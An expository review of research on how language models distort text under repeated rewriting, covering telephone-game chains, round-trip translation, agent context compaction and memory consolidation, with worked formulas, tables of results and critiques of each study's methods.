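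One of the starting texts is an angry message to someone who had sneered at the writer's military service in Vietnam. After 50 steps with GPT-3.5, the *continue* chain had become a tender farewell to a dead friend, and the *inspiration* chain a short essay on authentic relationships. The *rephrase* chain kept the subject and the complaint but softened the insults and dropped the quotations that supported the accusation. It also changed a fact. The original writer insists that the other person is no friend, but in the final version the writer announces the end of a friendship.

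Most measured properties kept changing after the first step, so testing a model on a single rewrite would have missed part of the effect. Toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero. Positivity changed a good deal in the looser tasks, but rephrasing largely preserved the original spread of positive and negative texts.

### Measuring the pull

To put numbers on this, Perez and colleagues plotted each chain's final score against its initial score and fitted a straight line:

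final = I + s × initial.

I is the line's intercept and s its slope. If s is 1 and I is 0, texts end where they began. If s is 0, the starting score makes no difference to where a text is likely to end. The researchers then asked what would happen if the final text became the start of another chain, and another after that. The score stops changing at the value x that satisfies x = I + s × x, so the attractor's position is

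x = I / (1 − s).

Each pass multiplies the distance from this point by s, which means that scores approach it only if s lies between −1 and 1.

With the invented values I = 0.3 and s = 0.4, the attractor is at 0.3 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5. A text that starts at −0.5 moves to 0.3 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.1, then to 0.34, then to about 0.44, and keeps approaching 0.5. The line describes whole chains, so each move represents 50 rewrites. If the pull were equally strong at every rewrite, a single rewrite would close less than 2% of the gap.

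Perez and colleagues define the attractor's strength as 1 − s and say that it runs from 0 to 1, which is right as long as s isn't negative. If s is −0.5, scores overshoot the attractor and land on the other side, half as far away as they started. Half the gap remains, but the formula gives a strength of 1.5. The expression 1 − |s| gives 0.5, and it also works when s isn't negative.

By this measure, every combination of model, task and property had an attractor. The pull was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. The estimated difference in strength between continuing and rephrasing was 0.22 to 0.42. Because these tasks differ in more than the freedom they allow, the researchers also asked Llama 3 8B to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". For every property except length, the pull grew as the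 model was given more freedom.

Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties. Perez and colleagues suggest this could come from fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which companies teach models to avoid offensive output but pay less attention to properties such as reading difficulty. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B had weaker attractors than most of the other models, and Llama 3 8B settled on less positive text than GPT-3.5 did. Bartlett similarly observed that each group has its own conventional form.

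A model's tendencies can also be malfunctions. In one *continue* chain about making the board game xiangqi accessible to people with disabilities, Mistral 7B went from 12 hashtags to 283 in a single step and later wrote almost nothing but hashtags. The researchers removed hashtags of this kind before their main analysis.

### Later chains, with some newer models

Later experiments support the idea that models have their own habits, but suggest that text doesn't always settle into a single version. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), eight models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, paraphrased texts for 15 rounds. The outputs tended to alternate between two versions, so that each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds before more than the one it came from. Switching between models or prompts didn't break the pattern. Paraphrases by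 other models also became more predictable to Llama 3 8B over the rounds, which suggests that different models share some of these habits.

These cycles mostly involve wording, and the models with the strongest cycles also tended to preserve meaning best. Wang and colleagues explain that the cycles occur because paraphrasing is reversible: if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. Summarizing isn't reversible, so there is little reason to expect an agent's summaries to alternate between two versions.

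Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had language models, mostly small ones, rephrase single sentences 50 times in a row. When the model always chose the most probable next word, the rephrasings soon fell into a loop. Given "We begin with a prologue", for example, Qwen2.5-7B kept alternating between "begin" and "start". The rephrasings repeated much less when the model sampled its words.

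The researchers then ran sampled chains for 500 steps with GPT-4o mini. Between 66 and 76% of them, depending on the type of text, were still producing new sentences in the last 50 steps, and at most 11% had narrowed to three sentences or fewer. Geng and colleagues conclude that these chains had not settled. However, the chains kept returning to a core of about ten sentences. The test also counts any change of wording as a new sentence, so a chain can appear unsettled even if its meaning and tone stay the same.

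The only recent model in these chains is DeepSeek V4 Flash, which Geng and colleagues alternated with GPT-4o mini. Some sentences still recurred in that mixture. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a paper on models that repeatedly rewrite programs, cites evidence that code also converges in structured ways when a model repeatedly tries to make it more readable. It also cites Tacheny's analysis, which distinguishes loops that contract toward an attractor from loops that spread out. So repeated rewriting doesn't always narrow a text, and whether the pull is weaker in newer and more careful models remains mostly untested.

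### How much a fitted line can prove

Perez and colleagues acknowledge that finding a fixed point with their method doesn't prove that an attractor exists. The line could be misleading in at least two ways.

Measurement error is one possible explanation for some of the weak pulls under rephrasing. Suppose rewriting never changed the tone of any text, but the scoring tool was somewhat unreliable. Some texts would get extreme initial scores by chance, and their final scores would on average be closer to the middle. The slope would then be below 1, and the formula would give an attractor at the average starting score. Measurement error can't explain the result for toxicity, which ended near zero rather than near the average starting score.

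The line can also merge two attractors into one. For example, starting scores might be spread evenly from −1 to 1, with every chain that starts below zero ending at −0.5 and every chain that starts above zero ending at 0.5. The best-fitting line then has a slope of 0.75 and puts the attractor at 0, even though no chain ends there. This problem is relevant in practice because the positivity scores of both Llama models split into two clusters.

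To check their method, the researchers estimated the attractors from the first ten steps alone and compared them with the texts after 50 steps. The scores had moved in the predicted direction. They judged this by eye, but the comparison is better evidence than the fit because they didn't use the later texts to make the estimate.

### The fitted attractor and the Bayesian prior

The two accounts are closer than they look. In the example of the ambiguous note, let p be the probability that the chain currently holds the likely reading. The next round's probability is

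0.713 + 0.109 × p,

which is a line with I = 0.713 and s = 0.109. The attractor formula gives 0.713 / 0.891 = 0.80, exactly the prior.

Griffiths and Kalish use the learner's prior to derive where the chain must end. Perez and colleagues describe where chains ended with two numbers, but don't explain why the attractor is there. The theorem also predicts a spread of outcomes, with individual chains moving among them indefinitely, whereas the fitted line predicts a single value. The long chains of Geng and colleagues look more like the spread the theorem predicts, though they hadn't reached a stable distribution after 500 steps.

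The Bayesian account also has a weakness, because someone could use it to explain any result. Perez and colleagues found that a model's attractors move when the task changes. A defender of the theorem can reply that the model has a different prior for each task, but that explains nothing unless someone can measure the prior separately. Zhu and Griffiths use chains to find the priors, which defines the prior as the end of the chain, so the end of the chain can't also test it. A fair test would first estimate a model's preferences from single answers, then check whether long chains end there.

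### From rephrasing to an agent's own history

Unlike the telephone game, each round of compaction also takes in new history, which could change where the summaries settle. In the earlier example, with I = 0.3 and s = 0.4, they settled at a positivity of 0.5. If the same values describe one round of compaction, and half of the text entering each round is new material with a positivity of −0.5, the summaries settle at 0.25 instead. The new material lowers their positivity, but they are still far more positive than the work they describe.

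That calculation treats tone as a simple average, and it can't represent a fact that appears only at the start of the job. The chain experiments are a closer match for such a fact. But they don't press the model to shorten the text, and its mistakes have no consequences, whereas an agent that misremembers a file name will soon get an error message. Other chain studies examine which kinds of content survive, such as emotional or threatening details, but the experiments here mostly measure tone and wording, and a summary can keep a neutral tone while getting the user's instruction wrong.

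Some parts of a compaction summary are also more constrained than others. Listing the files an agent changed leaves little room for choice, so it is closer to rephrasing. Anthropic's earlier default prompt also included a request for "learnings", which requires the model to interpret what happened and is closer to taking inspiration from a text. If less constrained tasks cause more drift in compaction, as they did in the telephone game, the lessons in a summary should shift toward the model's habits sooner than the list of files does.

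## The view that distortion comes from poor instructions and poor summarizers

A third view is that most of the damage comes from how the summary is written, and that developers can fix it. They choose the instructions, the sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each word), the length limit and the summarizer, and they can train the summarizer for the job. People who hold this view can accept that a short text has no room for everything, but they think today's summaries are so much worse than their length requires that better writing would remove most of the damage.

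The test of Anthropic's compaction service fits this claim, because the service's summaries left most of the available space unused. A summarizer can also invent things, which a longer limit wouldn't by itself prevent. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that an agent later treats anything in the summary as established, even if the agent's environment never produced it.

### Facts that disappear without any pressure to shorten

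Translation gives a cleaner test, because a translator has no reason to leave anything out. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small language models translate English passages into another language and back 100 times, each time starting from the previous round's English version. The 450 passages, each 100 to 200 words long, came from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. The models could write up to 8,000 tokens, so they always had room for a full translation.

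One news item was about a lorry driver who was fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round of translation through Thai, the driver had been replaced by a bus and the pounds by dollars. By the hundredth, the story was that a small car received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a large rock, and an explosion had been added.

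The researchers used five automatic measures of how closely each version matched the original in wording and meaning. To measure factual accuracy, they used FActScore, which splits a text into small separate claims and calculates the share that a reference supports, in this case the original passage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each claim. The score detects invented and altered claims, but a version that drops a fact can still score well, which is a minor limitation for translations but a serious one for summaries.

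The models preserved facts best through French, German and Dutch, and worst through Thai. On the news articles, Llama 3.1 8B lost facts on average more than four times as fast through Thai as through French, and Mistral 7B more than five times as fast. Mistral also lost facts faster than Llama in every language and on every type of text. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that the models saw too little Thai in training. If so, the damage depended heavily on the models' skill, as the third view predicts.

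Longer routes did worse. When every round passed through both French and Thai, with Llama or Mistral chosen at random for each step, the factual score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell to 0.063 after ten rounds. With Chinese and German added, it fell to 0.054, but the extra languages aren't the only difference, because the longer route also has more steps (50 translations in ten rounds, against 30). Adding a third model, Gemma 2 9B, to the shorter route left the ten-round score slightly higher, at 0.075. All three versions scored 0.04 after 100 rounds.

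### Less randomness and stricter instructions

To test the effect of temperature, the researchers had Llama repeatedly translate 30 news articles into French and back at five settings between nearly 0 and 1. At the lowest setting, the factual score dipped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, but at 1 it kept falling. One article reported that UEFA, European football's governing body, had fined the English and Irish associations after crowds booed the national anthems. The lowest-temperature chain still reported this correctly after 100 rounds. At 0.75, the text described the anthems themselves as offensive, and at 1 it said the penalties were for unspecified "incidents" before the match.

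The steadiness probably comes from having almost no randomness. The same input nearly always gives the same output, so a text that once translates back to itself stops changing. Compaction doesn't settle in this way, because every round adds new history. A low temperature also removes only random errors and leaves the model's consistent biases in place. In Griffiths and Kalish's model, learners who always picked the most likely reading of an ambiguous note turned an 80% preference into a certainty.

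The researchers also compared three prompts. The loosest only asked the model to translate, the standard one added that it should preserve all the original meaning, and the strictest forbade adding, omitting or changing any detail. Stricter prompts preserved more facts but didn't stop the loss, and Mohamed and colleagues conclude that distortion is unavoidable but reducible. That is a strong conclusion to draw from models of seven to nine billion parameters, although even the strongest models tested since then show some decline.

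The same models also distorted text without translating it. When they rephrased 30 news articles 100 times in English, with instructions to preserve the full meaning, factual accuracy fell steadily and hadn't leveled off by the end.

### The telephone game without a request for accuracy

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) more directly estimates the effect of one phrase in a prompt. The paper audits 576 studies that use language models to simulate groups of people, and argues that many of the prompts produced the behavior the researchers reported. It repeats five of the experiments, including a telephone game by Liu and colleagues in which each agent had to pass on a message "as accurately as possible".

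The replication used GPT-3.5 Turbo, 20 starting texts and 15 transmissions, with five runs per text. There were three conditions, with 100 chains in each:

- The original instruction to be as accurate as possible.
- A plain instruction to relay the message.
- An instruction to be as inaccurate as possible.

A tool called SimCSE scored how similar in meaning each message was to the original, with identical texts scoring 1. Similarity fell significantly faster when the prompt didn't ask for accuracy. The estimated difference was 0.011. The form of the statistical model suggests that this difference applies to each transmission, in which case it adds up to about 0.16 by the end of a chain, a substantial effect for a few words in the prompt.

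The paper also finds no significant difference between the plain instruction and the instruction to be inaccurate. But the p-value was 0.079, which is poor evidence that the two instructions have the same effect.

The replication makes it harder to treat earlier chain experiments as measurements of a model alone. The high fidelity that Liu and colleagues reported came partly from their instruction. Perez and colleagues also told models to keep the meaning in their rephrasing task, while their other two tasks invited change. The difference in pull between the tasks therefore partly reflects what the models were supposed to do. *The PIMMUR Principles* treats the version without the accuracy request as the model's natural behavior. I am cautious about that because "relay the message" is also a prompt.

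The finding is still encouraging for developers, because a request for accuracy is easy to add. Newer models may already summarize this accurately without one.

### Telling the summarizer what the summary is for

Summaries have to leave things out, so a summarizer must be told what the summary is for, as well as asked to be accurate. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Hippocam that keeps a list of its current purposes, with narrower ones nested inside broader ones. When the agent finishes with a purpose, a summarizer is told which purposes are complete and which are still open, and condenses that stretch of work. A second summarizer repeatedly condenses older material and keeps the record of what happened separate from reusable knowledge.

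In one experiment, researchers removed the stated purposes from the summarizer's instructions and used a memory test that mixes real tasks with filler questions. The share of filler that survived in the summaries rose from 14% to 63%. The agent's score fell from 88.7% to 65.6% when tasks were interleaved, and from 85.1% to 77.8% when they came one at a time. Each figure comes from a single run. The larger drop wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.11), and some of it came from grading and answering style, so the filler count is the more reliable result.

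A restaurant exercise from the same work shows how the wrong level of detail can lead to errors. Both versions of the agent received a full menu. The version with stated purposes kept the individual dishes, while the other kept mainly category names and number ranges. When the waiter later asked for an order, the version without stated purposes named a dish that wasn't on the menu.

Over many rounds, Hippocam's memory sometimes changed the way a developer would want, keeping a reusable lesson longer than the details of a single episode. In a simulated household, a note about using a desk lamp began as one concrete action and gained support as the action worked with other objects. The record of putting away a remote control at first included where the remote went, then shrank to an entry in a list of completed tasks, and finally lost its remaining details.

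These are selected cases, though. In a count of changes between successive summaries on another task, knowledge with no detected use stayed the same 95.8% of the time. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show unused knowledge fading in general. The household tasks are also a weak test of memory, since the agent still completed 94% of them when an empty placeholder replaced its older summaries.

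### Choosing and training a summarizer

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) kept the acting model fixed and changed only the summarizer. The acting model, GLM-4.7-Flash, tried to fix real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. It solved 49.0% with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50.5% with its own and 55.5% with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B. Rule-breaking also seems to depend more on the summarizer than on the acting model. But these runs averaged only about one summary each, so they show that a single summary matters but give little evidence about repeated ones.

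The same researchers then used reinforcement learning to train models to write summaries as part of the task. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. Summaries and actions received the same reward, based on whether the task succeeded. The researchers didn't score summaries separately, because a hand-made score might favor details that don't help the agent continue. GLM-4.7-Flash improved by 5.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, to 56.0%. Some of that gain may come from better programming, since the training covered both skills.

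Cursor, which makes the coding tool of that name, trains its Composer model in a similar way. According to a summary of its results on the developer site daily.dev, Composer made half as many compaction errors as a system with a carefully engineered prompt, and used a fifth of the tokens. In one run of 170 turns, it repeatedly reduced more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000 and still solved a hard programming problem. These are Cursor's figures for its own product, but they do compare training directly with prompting.

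A reward for the finished task is a crude way to teach summarizing. A good summary can precede a failure that had nothing to do with it, and a bad one can precede a lucky success. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a second signal, which measures how much the summary changes what the model does next. In simplified form, the distortion caused by a summary m is

D(m) = E[ Σ KL( π(· | m) ‖ π(· | h) ) ].

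Here h is the history before compaction, and π gives the model's probabilities for its next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The sum runs over the tokens the model writes after compaction, and E is the average over possible continuations.

Take the earlier example of a release that the user wanted on the test server. Suppose that with the full history the model would choose the test server with probability 0.9 and the live server with probability 0.1, but that the summary leaves out which server the user meant, so each now has probability 0.5. The divergence for that choice is

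0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

A summary that kept the original probabilities would have a distortion score of zero. Training rewards summaries with lower distortion and trains the model to act after compaction as it would have acted with the full history. With a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, this method beat training on task success alone by 4.6 points on a web research benchmark and 4.3 on SWE-bench Verified. The advantage was clearer when a smaller context window forced more frequent compaction.

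### What a faithful summarizer still can't know

*RECAP*'s training signal can miss details that matter in long jobs, because the sum stops at the next compaction or the end of the run, whichever comes first. If the agent won't need a detail until two compactions later, dropping it may cause no distortion in the steps the sum covers. Only the reward for the whole task can then favor keeping the detail, and that reward is the noisy signal the method was meant to supplement.

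*SUMONE* (2026) trains a small summarizer without predicting the agent's future task. It hides parts of agents' histories and rewards summaries that help to reconstruct them. But a short summary can't support the reconstruction of everything, so the summarizer still has to leave out details that a later task may need.

The same difficulty applies to instructions. The strictest prompt of Mohamed and colleagues forbids any omission, which a translator can at least try to obey but a summarizer can't, because summarizing requires leaving things out. An instruction to "keep everything important" leaves the model to judge what is important, and stating a purpose helps only with needs that someone can foresee. Suppose a user mentions, while working with an agent on a bug, that a colleague is away until the 12th. A careful summarizer would probably drop this, and reasonably so, but the detail would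 matter if the fix turned out to need that colleague's approval.

### Keeping the numbers

The best evidence that models can rewrite a memory carefully comes from Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*. They tested seven models on 1,514 tasks from five benchmarks, which involved finding answers in files, databases, documents and the web. With compaction on, the agent rewrote its memory after every step, recording its goal, completed work, open items, and the values it had computed with the evidence for them. On one benchmark, most models kept 92 to 100% of the computed values after each rewrite.

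The two ends of that range could produce very different results over a long run. A model that lost 8% of the remaining values in each rewrite would have 43% left after ten, while a model at 100% would lose none.

Compaction changed average accuracy by at most two points in any of the researchers' three groups of models, but its effect differed between long and short tasks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, which often gave up early, the effect was 2.5 points more favorable on the longest third of tasks than on the rest. These two models lost 8 points on short tasks because there was little to compress and every rewrite could drop a result. They often had to fetch dropped results again.

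GPT-5.5, by contrast, kept rechecking an answer it had already recorded. It normally took five to seven calls to answer which of four stock exchanges had the highest average market value among mining firms. With compaction, it recorded the same answer by the ninth call, then spent about 300 more actions verifying it. Across GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, 81% of repeated actions rechecked a result that was still in memory. Sourati and colleagues attribute this to a model distrusting its own result. The memory may have kept the answer without enough of the reasons to trust it, or the model may have ignored reasons that were there.

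The retention figure can't settle this because it counts only computed values. Suppose an agent notes that a server's timeout is "probably 30 seconds, except for uploads, which we haven't tested", and the next version reads "The timeout is 30 seconds". The new note keeps the number but drops the doubt and the exception, so an agent that relies on it may cut off a large upload halfway through.

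## Does the damage grow with each round of rewriting?

The three accounts imply different effects from extra rounds. If limited space is the only problem, ten rounds should do no more harm than one summary of the same final length. If each rewrite moves the text toward the form the model tends to produce, the damage should build up and then level off as the text nears that form. If poor summarizing is to blame, the result should depend on the model and its instructions. A clean test would change only the number of rewrites, keeping the model, material and final length the same. One set of experiments comes fairly close to this. Several others show the damage a single round does and how abruptly a loss can happen.

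### What a single round costs

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, measured one round of compaction at several lengths. Four models shortened lists of invented pharmacology facts, each giving a number for how strongly a compound acts on a target, and then answered questions about the exact values. The last column of the table, added here for comparison, shows the score a summarizer would get by copying part of the list word for word and dropping the rest.

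| Compression | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus | GPT-5.4 | Copying part of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 2× | 25% | 10% | 80% | 0% | 50% |
| 5× | 0% | 20% | 45% | 20% | 20% |
| 10× | 0% | 5% | 15% | 0% | 10% |
| 20× | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Only Opus clearly beat copying. GPT-5.4 had room for half the list but answered nothing correctly, so it must have used the space for something other than the values. At the same compression, one summarizer scored 80% and another 0%, which makes it hard to accept Zahn and Chana's conclusion that the loss comes from the architecture and not from any particular model. However, each setting had only about 20 questions, so one answer moves a score by five points, which may be why GPT-5.4 did better at 5× than at 2×.

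The paper more prominently reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 still recalled 40% of 2,000 facts after 36.7-fold compression. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the same model scored zero at much milder compression, or with the summary's length of about 3,000 characters. Forty percent of the list is 800 facts, which leaves fewer than four characters for each, and a value such as 47.3 alone takes four. The 40% figure is based on 20 questions, so the table is probably more reliable.

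### More rounds, but also less room

Zahn and Chana then repeated the compaction. They scattered 20 project decisions, such as using Python 3.11 instead of 3.12, through an 88-turn conversation, mentioning each one once. A model summarized the conversation, more work followed, and the model summarized again. Averaged over five runs, 91% of the decisions survived one round, 62% survived two and 46% survived three.

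Each round also made the summary shorter relative to the original, so these results don't show whether repeated rewriting itself increases the damage. Total compression went from 9× to 17× to 31×. At 31×, the conversation's 23,000 characters shrink to about 740, or 37 per decision if the summary contains nothing else. A single 31-fold summary might have lost just as much, but Zahn and Chana didn't test one. They write that the drift depends on the compression ratio, in which case the extra rounds may have added nothing.

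The amount of room in the prompt may also help explain why the agents that Sourati and colleagues tested kept nearly all their computed values at each rewrite. Compaction kept their prompts at about three times the size of the first one, compared with fourteen times without compaction, which is less than a fivefold reduction.

Colaco and Lahjouji varied how often compaction happened. An agent running on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, read a long document in pieces and then had to recall the twelve facts it contained. In one version, the agent regularly replaced its working memory with a summary. It recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts, and did worst when it compacted most often. In the other version, the agent kept every piece in an archive and retrieved the relevant ones when asked a question. Its recall stayed near 95% however often it compacted.

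Colaco and Lahjouji describe this as a comparison at the same average budget, but "budget" here can only refer to what the model reads at one time. The archive holds the whole document, so the two versions use very different amounts of storage. The gap shows how much it helps to keep the original, at least for a model this small. It doesn't measure the damage done by a second or third summary.

The experiment also doesn't establish their prediction that error grows faster than the number of compactions. Error rates ranged from 44 to 67%, so the highest was about one and a half times the lowest. If error grew in proportion to the number of compactions, doubling that number would double the error. Faster growth would produce a steeper rise than the one observed, unless the number of compactions hardly varied.

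Theory doesn't settle the question either. *MaxIM* (2026) proves that if each update loses at most ε bits of the relevant information, then t updates lose at most tε. The total loss can be zero if the memory has enough room. But the proof assumes the same cap on loss for every update, so it doesn't cover a summarizer that does worse as its material becomes more muddled.

### Losses that happen all at once

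In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) followed a much longer chain of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, audited 64 files of a large software project in one session, compacting whenever its context approached 100,000 tokens. At the start, it read ten invented facts, including a build-freeze code and a rollback deadline, from a file that the test program then deleted. The session went through 108 compactions, and Saha searched every summary for the facts.

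The first summary contained none of the ten facts on the list. All ten reappeared in summaries 30 and 31, after one of the agent's own searches happened to bring the list back into its context, and then they disappeared for good. Every summary contained either all ten facts or none. For this list, the first of the 108 rounds removed everything, and later rounds could remove facts only after the search had restored them.

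In a second run, with 138 compactions, software put the ten facts back into the agent's context after each compaction. The first three summaries still left them out. All ten appeared in 53 of the next 63 summaries, and none appeared in the last 72. Saha doesn't fully explain the change. The facts were in the summarizer's input throughout, so the later omissions didn't happen because earlier summaries had lost them.

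There was only one run of each kind, and the search would have missed a reworded fact. The facts also had nothing to do with auditing files, so leaving them out was fairly reasonable until the final step, when the agent had to report them. The agent's confusion about the assignment itself in the second run is more worrying. The job had sixteen phases, but the agent lost track of them, skipped two, and invented a numbering that eventually reached "Phase 52: Files 203–206". Later summaries repeated the invented numbering, and the agent audited finished files again because of it.

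Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe another sudden loss in *Agentic Context Engineering*, which they call context collapse. Their example comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps. The agent used Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model keeps a store of useful strategies and rewrites it as it works. At step 60, the store held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the store to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent reached without adapting its context.

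This is a single selected case, so it is weak evidence of how often such collapses happen. But a developer who tested the memory at step 60 would have judged it useful, even though one step later it was worse than having no memory.

Average retention across many agents can also fall smoothly when individual agents lose their facts suddenly. If each agent has a 10% chance, in every round, of dropping its whole list of facts, then on average 90% of the facts survive one round, 81% survive two and 73% survive three. The averages would be the same if every agent steadily lost a tenth of its remaining facts each round. A developer would want to know which was happening, because a sudden loss is easy to detect from the length of the summary, unlike a gradual one.

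### The same solutions, consolidated once or many times

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) came closest to a clean test in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They studied agents that consolidate past work into general lessons and read those lessons before the next task.

Their main test used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI. The solver sees pairs of colored grids and has to write a program that turns each input grid into its output. Each puzzle has a rule that changes certain objects in the grid, for example by recoloring them. The puzzles came from six families, which differ in which objects the rule changes, such as the largest ones or those inside a frame.

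The researchers chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory, and gave it the correct solutions to learn from. In one condition, it wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions in a single update. In the other, called streaming, it updated its lessons after every puzzle and went through the set ten times. Then it tried the same 19 puzzles again.

GPT-5.4 solved 18 problems with the lessons from a single update, but only 10 (53%) with the streamed lessons. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives the failure rate as 54%, while the counts in the body put it at 47%. Repeating the single update up to 50 times, with all the solutions in view each time, did no comparable harm. So rewriting alone wasn't enough to cause the drop. The model also had to be working from its old lessons and one new solution at a time.

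When the researchers repeated the experiment ten times, the single update averaged 70.0% and streaming 55.8%. The gap shrank from 42 points to 14, which is still too large to put down to chance. They also tried a larger set of 33 puzzles:

| Lessons in memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one pass through the puzzles | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
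| After ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

After one pass, the average success rate had barely changed, but GPT-5.4 could no longer solve eleven of the puzzles. To keep the average that high, it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The first pass therefore produced lessons that helped with most of the puzzles but made the rest unsolvable. By the tenth pass, the success rate on the 20 puzzles it could still solve had fallen to about 64%, so the later updates mostly damaged the part of the memory that had been helping.

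The larger set also casts doubt on the 100% starting point. It includes only puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory, and the model averaged only 58.5% on them. If the original 19 puzzles are among these 33, its average on those 19 was at most about 65%. Much of the perfect score would then be due to picking puzzles after a lucky run, and the fall from 100% to 53% would exaggerate the damage. The comparison between one update and many is more reliable because both conditions used the same puzzles.

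### Memories that improve before they decline

An agent that keeps learning from new tasks can benefit from its memory at first. Zhang, Lin and colleagues let four recent models freely inspect, revise and delete their own notes in OpenCode, a coding agent, and tested them at intervals on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score | Step of best score | Score at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
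| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 32 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 64 | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 64 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 128 | 18% |

All four models declined from their best score, but not all of them ended up below their score without memory. Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above it, although one of the paper's captions implies otherwise. Some decline would be expected even if the memory stayed equally good, because the highest of several noisy results is partly luck. GPT-5.5's best score was only one puzzle above its score without memory. The drops of eleven puzzles for GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are harder to attribute to luck.

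Other tasks showed similar curves. In ScienceWorld, a text game about school science, GPT-5.4-mini's score peaked around step 20 and then fell through step 100. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the success rate was 64% with memory built from 8 examples but 20% with memory built from 128, the same as with no memory.

Scores don't always keep falling with more rewriting. In ten repeated runs, GPT-5.4 scored 51.8% at step 100, 41.0% at step 200 and 43.2% at step 400 when it updated its lessons after every puzzle. When it consolidated 32 puzzles at a time, it scored 56.2%, 50.4% and 59.0% at the same steps. Both final scores were above the 38.6% it scored with no memory. Larger batches mean fewer rewrites for the same number of puzzles, and they let the model compare more puzzles before it writes. Either difference could explain the higher scores.

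### What the raw solutions were worth

To test whether the experience itself was at fault, Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran a control in which GPT-5.4 kept the earlier solutions in its context and wrote no lessons. It averaged 76.6% over ten runs, and the score didn't decline as solutions accumulated. The experience was therefore useful, but most of its value was lost when the model turned it into lessons after every puzzle.

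As in the twelve-fact experiment, the raw solutions take up much more space than the lessons, so the comparison doesn't control for length. Raw records also did better in some tests but not all. On simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 91% of the time with its raw logs, 57 to 75% with three methods that write lessons, and 52% with no memory. But on AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 74% with lessons from one of those methods and at most 70% with raw logs.

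The researchers then restricted what the model could do when it updated its lessons after each puzzle.

| What GPT-5.4 could do | Accuracy at step 400 |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and edit lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep raw solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

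Forbidding edits while still allowing deletion raised accuracy by about 21 points. Hiding the old lessons from a model that could only add new ones raised it by 20. These two effects are practically equal, and the restricted versions have no error estimates, although Zhang, Lin and colleagues call editing the most damaging step. Hiding the old lessons didn't help when the model worked through eight puzzles at a time. It also isn't a practical fix, because a model that can't see its old lessons keeps writing duplicates, which in one setting exceeded the context window.

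These results complicate a common argument for notes that an agent only adds to. *ConCise* (2026) argues that losses don't accumulate over rounds if the agent never compresses a note again. This is true of the old notes, but a model that reads a mistaken note can repeat the mistake in a new one, and GPT-5.4 scored only 50.0% when it could add lessons but never change them.

### How the lessons went wrong

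Many of the bad lessons began with grouping unrelated puzzles together. When GPT-5.4 could decide when to consolidate, it eventually kept examples of all six puzzle families, but only after 568 puzzles. When it had to write lessons from every batch of eight, it often merged families that had little in common. In one run, ten passes through 19 puzzles left a single entry in memory: find the frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out the objects inside. When GPT-5.4 later attempted a puzzle whose rule was to remove objects of one color, it followed the entry and got none of the ten test grids right, whereas it got all ten right without memory.

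Rewriting also tends to remove the conditions under which a lesson applies, and a procedure that is right for one task can be wrong for a similar one. In ALFWorld, lessons about putting objects away misled the agent when it had to clean the object first. In ScienceWorld, the researchers compared one memory carried through 15 tasks with memories written afresh for each task. The carried memory accumulated overly general entries about five times as fast, according to a model they used as a judge.

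A narrow set of examples caused the opposite problem. After repeatedly consolidating puzzles from one family, the agent still solved exact repeats but failed simple variations. Its lessons had become too specific to the examples it had seen.

Sometimes the model made up a rule. In a run of 200 puzzles, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 its failed attempts as well as its successes, hoping it would remove bad lessons. At the end, two of the five entries in its memory described how to shift the strokes of letter-like shapes, although no puzzle worked that way. The researchers traced the idea to a line of code that kept appearing in the failed programs.

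Tirmazi and colleagues point out that later rounds of rewriting can only discard information about the original history. However, a rewrite that discards information can also add false claims to the text.

### The shape of the curve

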